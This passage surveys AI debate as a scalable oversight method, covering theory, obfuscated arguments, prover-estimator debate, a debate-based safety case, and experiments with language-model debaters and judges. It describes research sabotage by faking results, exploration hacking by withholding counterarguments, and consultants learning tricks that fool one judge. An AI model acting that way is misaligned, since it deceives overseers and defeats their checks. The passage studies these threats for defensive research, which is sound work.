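An honest player argued for the correct digit and a liar argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel, up to a total of four or six, and could not misstate its value. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. Both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search, so they roughly approximated perfect players. For each image, the honest player had to beat the liar on all nine wrong digits.

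| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest player's wins, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the last column, the liar won if the judge ranked any wrong digit highest out of all ten. This is much easier for the liar, who can start by suggesting a 3 and end up with an 8. If the liar has to commit to one wrong digit, the honest player can choose pixels that rule out that digit. For the same reason, Alice may not switch her answer to Hawaii.

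With six pixels and a fixed lie, some lie still beat the truth on about 11 per cent of the images. Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that players could reveal only pixels with some ink in them. This rule stopped an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The results show that a weak judge can be much more accurate when debaters choose the evidence than when it is chosen at random. They don't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent, since the experiment had no condition in which one player chose all the pixels. Every statement in the experiment was also guaranteed to be true, which isn't the case in most debates.

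### When nobody challenges a claim

Players who say only true things can still lead a judge to a false conclusion. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a game in which each statement reveals one fact about the world and nobody can lie. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the players' reasons for choosing it.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound, and the judge initially gives each cable a 50 per cent chance of being sound. All ten are in fact sound. Each player has five turns. Alice reveals five sound cables, while Bob reveals only irrelevant facts about the paint. The judge now thinks the bridge has a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, since five cables are still unknown. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs many more facts than the other. They prove that the judge reaches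 the true answer if each player has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. With one turn fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

A dishonest player can also use up the honest player's turns. Bob reveals a fact that seems to refute Alice's case, and she has to use a turn to reveal another fact that explains it away. If he has enough such facts, she never gets to present her own evidence.

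The bridge problem disappears if Alice can make a general claim. She says that all ten cables are sound, and Bob has to name a broken one for the judge to inspect. He can't, so she wins after one exchange. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to be critical to the success of debate, but the claims help only if the judge gives Alice credit when Bob doesn't refute them.

Irving and colleagues saw this when people played a game in which a judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal only one pixel. If Alice said a certain pixel was green and Bob knew it wasn't, he could reveal it and win, so the judge could assume that a claim he let pass was true. They report that lying was extremely difficult in informal play once people knew how the game worked.

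Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a judge who just gives an honest opinion might not follow this rule. For example, suppose a judge who can add only two numbers has to decide the sum of a long list. Alice gives a total and offers to break it down into the sums of the two halves. If the judge doesn't trust the players, these sums are more unsupported claims. If the judge trusts Alice, she has no reason to break the total down, because that would give Bob more to attack.

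Christiano replied that the judge should assume that a player could have defended an unchallenged claim in the remaining turns. If no turns remain, the lack of a challenge is not evidence for the claim. This rule gives Alice a reason to justify her total and Bob a reason to challenge false claims. Christiano admitted that the assumption is wrong early in training, when the players don't yet know how to challenge anything.

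Kovařík and Carey also suggest that an overseer who doesn't know the true answer can check a debate by running it twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. In their model, if speaking last gives a debater a large advantage, the debate is probably far from the truth. A small advantage is less informative, because a judge with a strong bias might reach the same wrong verdict in either order.

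### Outer aligned at optimum

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what we want. No real training reaches optimal performance, but if an objective has this property, optimising harder for it is less likely to produce the failures that Goodhart's law predicts.

Hubinger thinks there is a good case that one version of amplification has the property. In this version, a developer trains a model to imitate the answer a person would give after consulting the model. A perfectly trained model would be equivalent to a huge tree of people who consult other people, and we know something about how people behave. We have no comparable knowledge of perfect debate with a human judge. To be confident in it, we would have to predict superhuman play in a game where people assess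 arbitrary strings of text. He also suspects that some falsehoods are easier to argue for than the truth, because there are fewer ways to attack them.

The PSPACE theorem answers part of this objection. We can know that perfect play in the prime-counting game ends with the right number without predicting Alice's and Bob's moves, because we know the judge's rule. No one can write down the corresponding rule for a human judge, so Hubinger's objection is serious for debates that people decide.

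Wei Dai pointed out a problem with his alternative. A tree of people is trivially safe if its members are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little without saying what it can do. Hubinger agreed, and thought the tree was more likely to be too weak than unsafe. Another commenter expected that many problems would need a search for answers that people approve of, which brings back the original danger. This commenter suggested limiting debaters to quotations from human writing or to a fixed library of statements. That would remove many strange and manipulative arguments, but also any true argument that nobody has written down.

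When both players are perfect, the winning argument might not answer the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* gives an example in which the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice says 4, while Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction. A judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob's answer so as to train the system to offer such information in future. This could happen even if the judge never comes to believe anything false.

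A commenter objected that the judge can read Bob's advice and still give the win to Alice. The author replied that if people ask when to have lunch while their building is on fire, few judges would reward a player for answering "one o'clock" instead of warning them about the fire. The author accepts that ignoring the question may sometimes be right, but worries that it would make manipulation harder to detect. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" mostly avoids the problem, but limits what an overseer can ask.

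### Biased consumers and biased judges

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, compares debate to an efficient market. If a seller charges more than a product costs to make, a competitor undercuts them. If a debater makes a weaker argument than they could have, the opponent takes advantage. In both cases, more capable competitors bring the outcome closer to an optimum.

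But an efficient market gives consumers what they will pay for, which may not be what is good for them. In the essay's example, people expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they get. If a lollipop costs 20 pence to make and gives 10 pence worth of enjoyment, buyers expect 30 pence worth. Competition brings the price down to 20 pence, and people keep buying, losing 10 pence each time. More competition won't correct this, because the sellers aren't making a mistake. Likewise, two perfect debaters will give a biased judge the most persuasive arguments available, and the outcome will reflect the bias.

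Human judges are likely to be biased. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote, although a vote won't remove a bias that most people share.

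The essay's other objection is that refuting a false argument can take much longer than making it. Its example is a simple argument for a minimum wage, which the author thinks is wrong but would take a slim textbook to refute. Every page of the textbook gives the opponent something to attack, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If the truth usually takes longer to explain, the dishonest player has a systematic advantage.

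One commenter called this "a feature, not a bug", because longer arguments are less likely to be sound. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, an argument with ten steps is sound about 90 per cent of the time and one with 300 steps about 5 per cent of the time. Other things being equal, a judge should therefore be more suspicious of the longer argument before checking it. But this doesn't help when the longer argument is sound and the shorter one isn't, which is the essay's concern.

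Cross-examination is a better reply. A debater who challenges a textbook has to name one faulty step, and if every step is sound, a reliable judge will reject the challenge, however long the book is. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole book. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. Bob can narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others that Alice accepts. Someone who knows basic logic can often decide this without knowing what the technical terms mean.

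Long arguments become a problem again if the judge makes mistakes, just as more checks made the conference organiser more likely to fail a good schedule. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound step in 500, a textbook with 1,000 steps has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one that the judge would reject, compared with 2 per cent for a ten-step argument. A perfect opponent will find any such step. The dishonest player needs only one short argument with a false step that the judge accepts.

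Another reply to the essay is that every way of forming beliefs depends on its starting assumptions, so it is unfair to expect debate to work with bad ones. That is true, but a person thinking alone comes across only some of the arguments that exploit their biases, while perfect debaters search for them.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

A proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, changes the rules to allow for a human judge's mistakes. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before they start, Bob chooses at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these, he can replace the judge's answer with his own.

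If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions Bob is allowed to pick. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is one in a thousand, so that Bob can overrule the person on 1,000 of them. An argument that depends on three answers will fail, because Bob will change all three. One that depends on the majority of 5,000 answers will survive if they all agree. The rule therefore improves soundness, because Alice can no longer win by exploiting a few of the person's mistakes, but it reduces completeness, because she also can't prove a truth that depends on a few correct answers.

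Dai doubted that many useful arguments would survive, because the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and Bob could then overrule them all. He also asked how anyone could measure ε without an independent source of correct answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time can check some of the answers. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, though in the reply's words this "isn't amazing".

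The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. Debaters can steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet. A person who gets one ordinary question in a thousand wrong might get most of the strange ones wrong.

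## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate about how many primes lie below a 100-digit number takes only about 330 halvings, but at each one Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong. A perfect player can find out by counting, but a player with limited computing power may be certain that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they tried debate with people.

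### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a question stood in for powerful AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a clearly worse one. A judge who didn't know the subject had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted rules that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage, so it aimed for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

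The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water.)

The first judges were online crowd workers, who tended to rush. But the debates still didn't work reliably with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports later experiments in which the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

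Better judges weren't enough, so the team also changed the rules. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The new rules divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, in 250 characters or less, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede or challenge an objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, until the dispute came down to a small claim that decided the debate.

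This made ambiguity a bigger problem. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater could say "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent denied that the water spills over, the debater could say it meant the ice and the air together. The fix was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the original statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters who got a surprising answer went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate from there.

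The team also had to change how it scored probabilities. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team switched to a logarithmic score, under which exaggerating gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

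Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a question about two pipes squirting water. If no energy is lost, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but, playing the honest side, couldn't find the faulty step.

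A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But the team meant the rounds to let a judge decide one small claim, rather than weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand. For that, the honest debater has to know which claim to attack.

### Knowing that a step is wrong without knowing which

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long and neither knows which few of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes and had not been factored when they wrote.

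Two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that it does, without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could always say which, as the dishonest debater repeated the move on smaller and smaller ranges, could factor RSA-2048. An honest debater who guesses has to be right about a thousand times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^300.

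The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the proof of the test must have a mistake somewhere but that they can't find it. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that some unknown step is wrong. Any step the judge checks will be right if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly right if it comes from the dishonest one.

Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can show a flaw is unsound, because the judge will accept the dishonest argument. Rejecting every long argument that might contain a flaw makes the judge incomplete, because this rules out the honest argument too.

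Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that there isn't one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and as far as the researchers could see, every physics question they were studying had a misleading argument of this kind.

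The researchers looked for a way to identify such misleading arguments. A misleading argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led its author to a belief, but an honest expert who solved a problem by intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson. Misleading arguments are long and depend on every step, but so are many honest ones. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each argument had been written out. When the debaters disagreed most about a final claim, one gave it a probability of roughly 100 per cent and the other 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

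A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument is misleading in this way. The reply was that the debater's evidence may be a feeling, built up over many physics problems, that a certain approach will get messy, and that a layperson can't check this.

The experiments show that the problem arises in ordinary language, but not how often. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also couldn't tell whether trained AI systems would use the strategy more or less than people do.

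### What a judge learns from checking steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If one step is wrong, the judge finds it 2 per cent of the time. If a false conclusion requires a tenth of the steps to be wrong, the judge finds at least one of those wrong steps about 88 per cent of the time. The table assumes that the judge starts out 50 per cent confident that the argument is sound, and that an unsound argument has exactly the given number of wrong steps.

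| Wrong steps in an unsound argument | Chance that 20 checks find one | Judge's confidence if all 20 pass | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50.5% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 55% | about 260 |
| 100 | 88% | 89% | 29 |

In the first row, 20 successful checks are almost no evidence that an argument is sound, since an unsound one would pass them 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

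### Debaters with limited computing power

A debater with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because it could check every step and show the judge the flawed one. Opt, the imaginary search box, would find a factor of RSA-2048 in about 1,024 trial divisions. The PSPACE theorem for debate assumes debaters like this, as does the proof by Barnes and colleagues that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a larger class whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long proofs.

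The OpenAI researchers never expected to have debaters with unlimited abilities. They hoped that the concepts a debater had learned would work as shortcuts through an enormous argument, so that it could always tell which part to attack. But a physicist's shortcuts help with physicists' arguments, and may be no use for finding a mistake in an argument that someone has broken into hundreds of steps for a layperson.

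Barnes and Christiano now think that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and sends Arthur a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may use random numbers. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if

- when the answer is "yes", some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3;
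- when the answer is "no", every proof makes him accept with probability at most 1/3.

MA is therefore NP with a checker that can toss coins. With debaters this limited, the judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could have checked all of it. They might as well write out the whole argument and have a model that imitates a human judge check every step. People could still rely on arguments too long to read, but they would lose the exponential saving that made debate attractive. This approach also leaves out much of what experts know, because an expert may be justified in being 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

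*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) accepts part of this restriction. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. In return, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For example, a debater who defends a large change to a program would have to document how every piece of the code works before anyone questioned it.

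### Prover-estimator debate

In the earlier rules, Bob loses if he can't find the bad step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask him only to say how likely each step is to be wrong. A person who reviews code can often do this, judging where bugs are likely without finding one. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes".
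2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw, using Bob's probabilities, selects one combination. If it implies that the main claim is true, the result is 1, and otherwise 0. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
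5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small opening reward if an answer drawn at random using Bob's first probability matches hers. The stakes rise each round and are highest when the person judges.

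Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would attack one at random and lose nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Every draw from his distribution contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

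### Stability

The rules must also stop Bob from lying. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. His probabilities are still consistent, so Alice gains nothing until the last round. The person then confirms the subclaim she chose, and she gains 0.1. An honest Bob would have lost only the opening payment.

That payment depends on a number ρ. The stakes multiply by ρ at each stage and reach 1 in the last round, so with one split into subclaims, the opening payment is 1/ρ². If ρ is 10, Bob loses 0.01 by being honest and 0.1 by lying. If ρ is 2, he loses 0.25 by being honest, which is more than he loses by lying. ρ must therefore be large enough for the argument under debate.

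How much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion depends on how delicate the argument is. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, since ten 1 per cent risks can add up to 10 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a sturdier example: two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

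The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^d, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If each claim depends on two halves that must both be true, ρ is 2, and ten splits need on the order of 1,024 debates. This is no fewer than the number of steps at the bottom of the argument. If each claim instead has three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to support it, ρ is 1.5, and ten splits need on the order of 58 debates, although the full argument has 59,049 steps at the bottom.

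### The theorem and its gaps

The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin of error that can be as small as one likes.

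If Alice is right on 80 per cent of questions, she can earn only about 80 per cent of what an honest Alice would. Soundness doesn't require her argument to be stable. If it is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct, which makes people miss a true answer rather than accept a false one.

The Bob in the theorem needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor becomes more than 80 million times larger when q goes from two to ten. This is a problem because a sturdy argument needs some redundancy, which adds subclaims.

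A second theorem covers training in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly optimal response. If neither can do much better, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions. The theorem assumes that her arguments are unstable on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and contain subclaims she can't answer on at most the same fraction. With ρ = 2, ten splits (d = 10) and ε = 1 per cent, it guarantees more than 95 per cent accuracy but allows only about one exception of each kind in 200,000 questions.

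The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find him. It constructs him by gradually correcting his probabilities against the true answers, and getting those answers would take exponential computation. The proof leaves open whether ordinary training would find such a Bob. The theorem also covers only average payoffs, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will pick the right side in every debate.

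Nobody knows how many useful questions have stable arguments, either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that evidence from many noisy experiments may be stable, while mathematical proofs usually aren't, and that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean. Nobody has proved whether stability is necessary. An error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

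### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine a company that gives an AI agent research questions in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

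Debate training is supposed to limit how often the agent is wrong, and further training during use to maintain that limit. The company then argues that so few errors can't do serious damage, even if each one is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and at most 0.1 per cent are bad, there are at most ten bad actions. That is acceptable if successful sabotage would take, say, 50 bad actions.

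The case requires, among other things, a proof that prover-estimator debate gives nearly the same answers as a process, too large to run, in which people judge every possible line of argument. It also requires a proof that Bob needs only polynomially more computation than Alice. The corrected theorem provides much of both proofs for stable arguments. But the case also requires evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the box for this evidence empty in their diagram.

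They also need training to reach the right equilibrium. A model could prevent this by exploration hacking, avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed and checking whether her reward falls, but they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

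The human judgements must also be free of large systematic errors. Ambiguity is a problem again because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. They judge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and it covers only settings in which a few mistakes are tolerable.

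### Counting only checks that can catch a false claim

The work on deliberation as interactive proof dispenses with the opponent. Zhang and colleagues, whose organiser checks a conference schedule, count a check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI model says. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

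q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

With δ at 5 per cent and a reviewer who never makes a mistake, 29 random checks are enough if a false claim breaks at least a tenth of the requirements. If it may break only one in 1,000, the reviewer needs 2,995. For a reviewer who performs 98 per cent of checks correctly, the first figure rises to 30, and the theorem guarantees only that a true claim passes at least about 55 per cent of the time. In the second case, which is the obfuscated argument problem with human error included, the guaranteed rate is practically zero.

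Some tasks have much better checks. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Freivalds' method multiplies B by a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the same list. If even one of C's million entries is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five checks would therefore accept a wrong product at most 1 time in 32, whereas inspecting five random entries would find a single error once in 200,000 tries. Zhang and colleagues find, using assumed figures for how demanding each task is, that a person can meet targets for both kinds of error with five such checks, but not by multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort.

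An argument about an iceberg has no obvious check of this kind, and c is uncertain even for single steps. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used a language model as the reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

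## Experiments that make debaters more persuasive and measure the judge's accuracy

In the OpenAI physics debates, people argued both sides. Most later experiments use language models as debaters, which lets researchers make the debaters more persuasive and then count how many answers the judge gets right. The experimenters know the right answer to each question, but the judge doesn't and also lacks something the debaters have, such as a text, specialist knowledge or skill.

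The two debaters are usually copies of one model. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

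Researchers can measure persuasiveness without an answer key. Debater A is more persuasive than debater B if A wins more than half of their debates when they swap sides and argue each question again. In consultancy, persuasiveness is just how often the judge agrees. This ties it to accuracy in a way that is easy to overlook. Let r be the share of right consultants that the judge believes, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

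persuasiveness = (r + w)/2, and accuracy = (r + 1 − w)/2.

If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, the judge must accept at least 80 per cent of the wrong answers, so accuracy can't exceed 60 per cent. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. Debate doesn't have this limit, because one side always loses when a model debates a copy of itself. Extra skill raises accuracy if it helps the side with the right answer more than the other side.

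### Stories that the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two answers and the arguments. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. To make the arguments more persuasive, they generated up to 16 versions of each and kept the one that GPT-4-Turbo, which also couldn't see the story, predicted would be most convincing.

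| Judge | Accuracy with no arguments | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent. The researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters on 291 questions. Debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were therefore more accurate when they watched better debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the best from a larger set of arguments helped wrong consultants more than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

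Some of that fall was due to a gullible judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 60 per cent ceiling on accuracy applies.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore started by training GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to make it a less trusting judge. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about the same kind of story. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up after each, and trained the model towards the more convincing one without using the right answers.

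On 433 test questions, training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), or about 17 questions. After consultants were trained in the same way, the judge agreed with them 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but the training had no detectable effect on the judge's accuracy.

Training also led the debater to quote almost twice as much of the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked on one particular judge.

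Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out where debate's advantage comes from. Averaged over all stages of training, ordinary consultancy gave 68 per cent accuracy. Having the judge assess a consultant for each answer separately, then combining the two verdicts, gave 72 per cent. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75 per cent, and debate gave 77 per cent.

The third of these conditions, which they call double consultancy, matches the simple model's comparison of B(a) for two answers, except that a trained model replaces the perfect optimiser. Debate adds replies, which seem to have helped the judge very little here. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as those with two. Either the small debaters were bad at refutation or the judge made no use of it. The theoretical case for debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to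 tell, so these results support giving the judge both sides more than they support that theory.

### Judges who can see everything

When the judge can't see the story, any genuine quotation gives it new information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge had the whole problem and the proposed solution, and lacked only skill. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

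Elasky and colleagues tested a method in which a proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it as it saw fit, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, to see which method's verdicts would be a more accurate reward for training the stronger model.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying right solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are right and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 70 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 41 per cent because its score for identifying wrong solutions is zero.

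| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (p < 0.01) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (p < 0.01) | 100% → 100% |
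| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, though it was still clearly above zero.

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and since each pair met both conditions or neither, it's hard to say which matters more. But a developer could measure both before relying on debate.

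Where debate helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Later rounds of argument again made little difference, as verdicts after the critic's first statement matched verdicts after the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

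### Judges who already have an opinion

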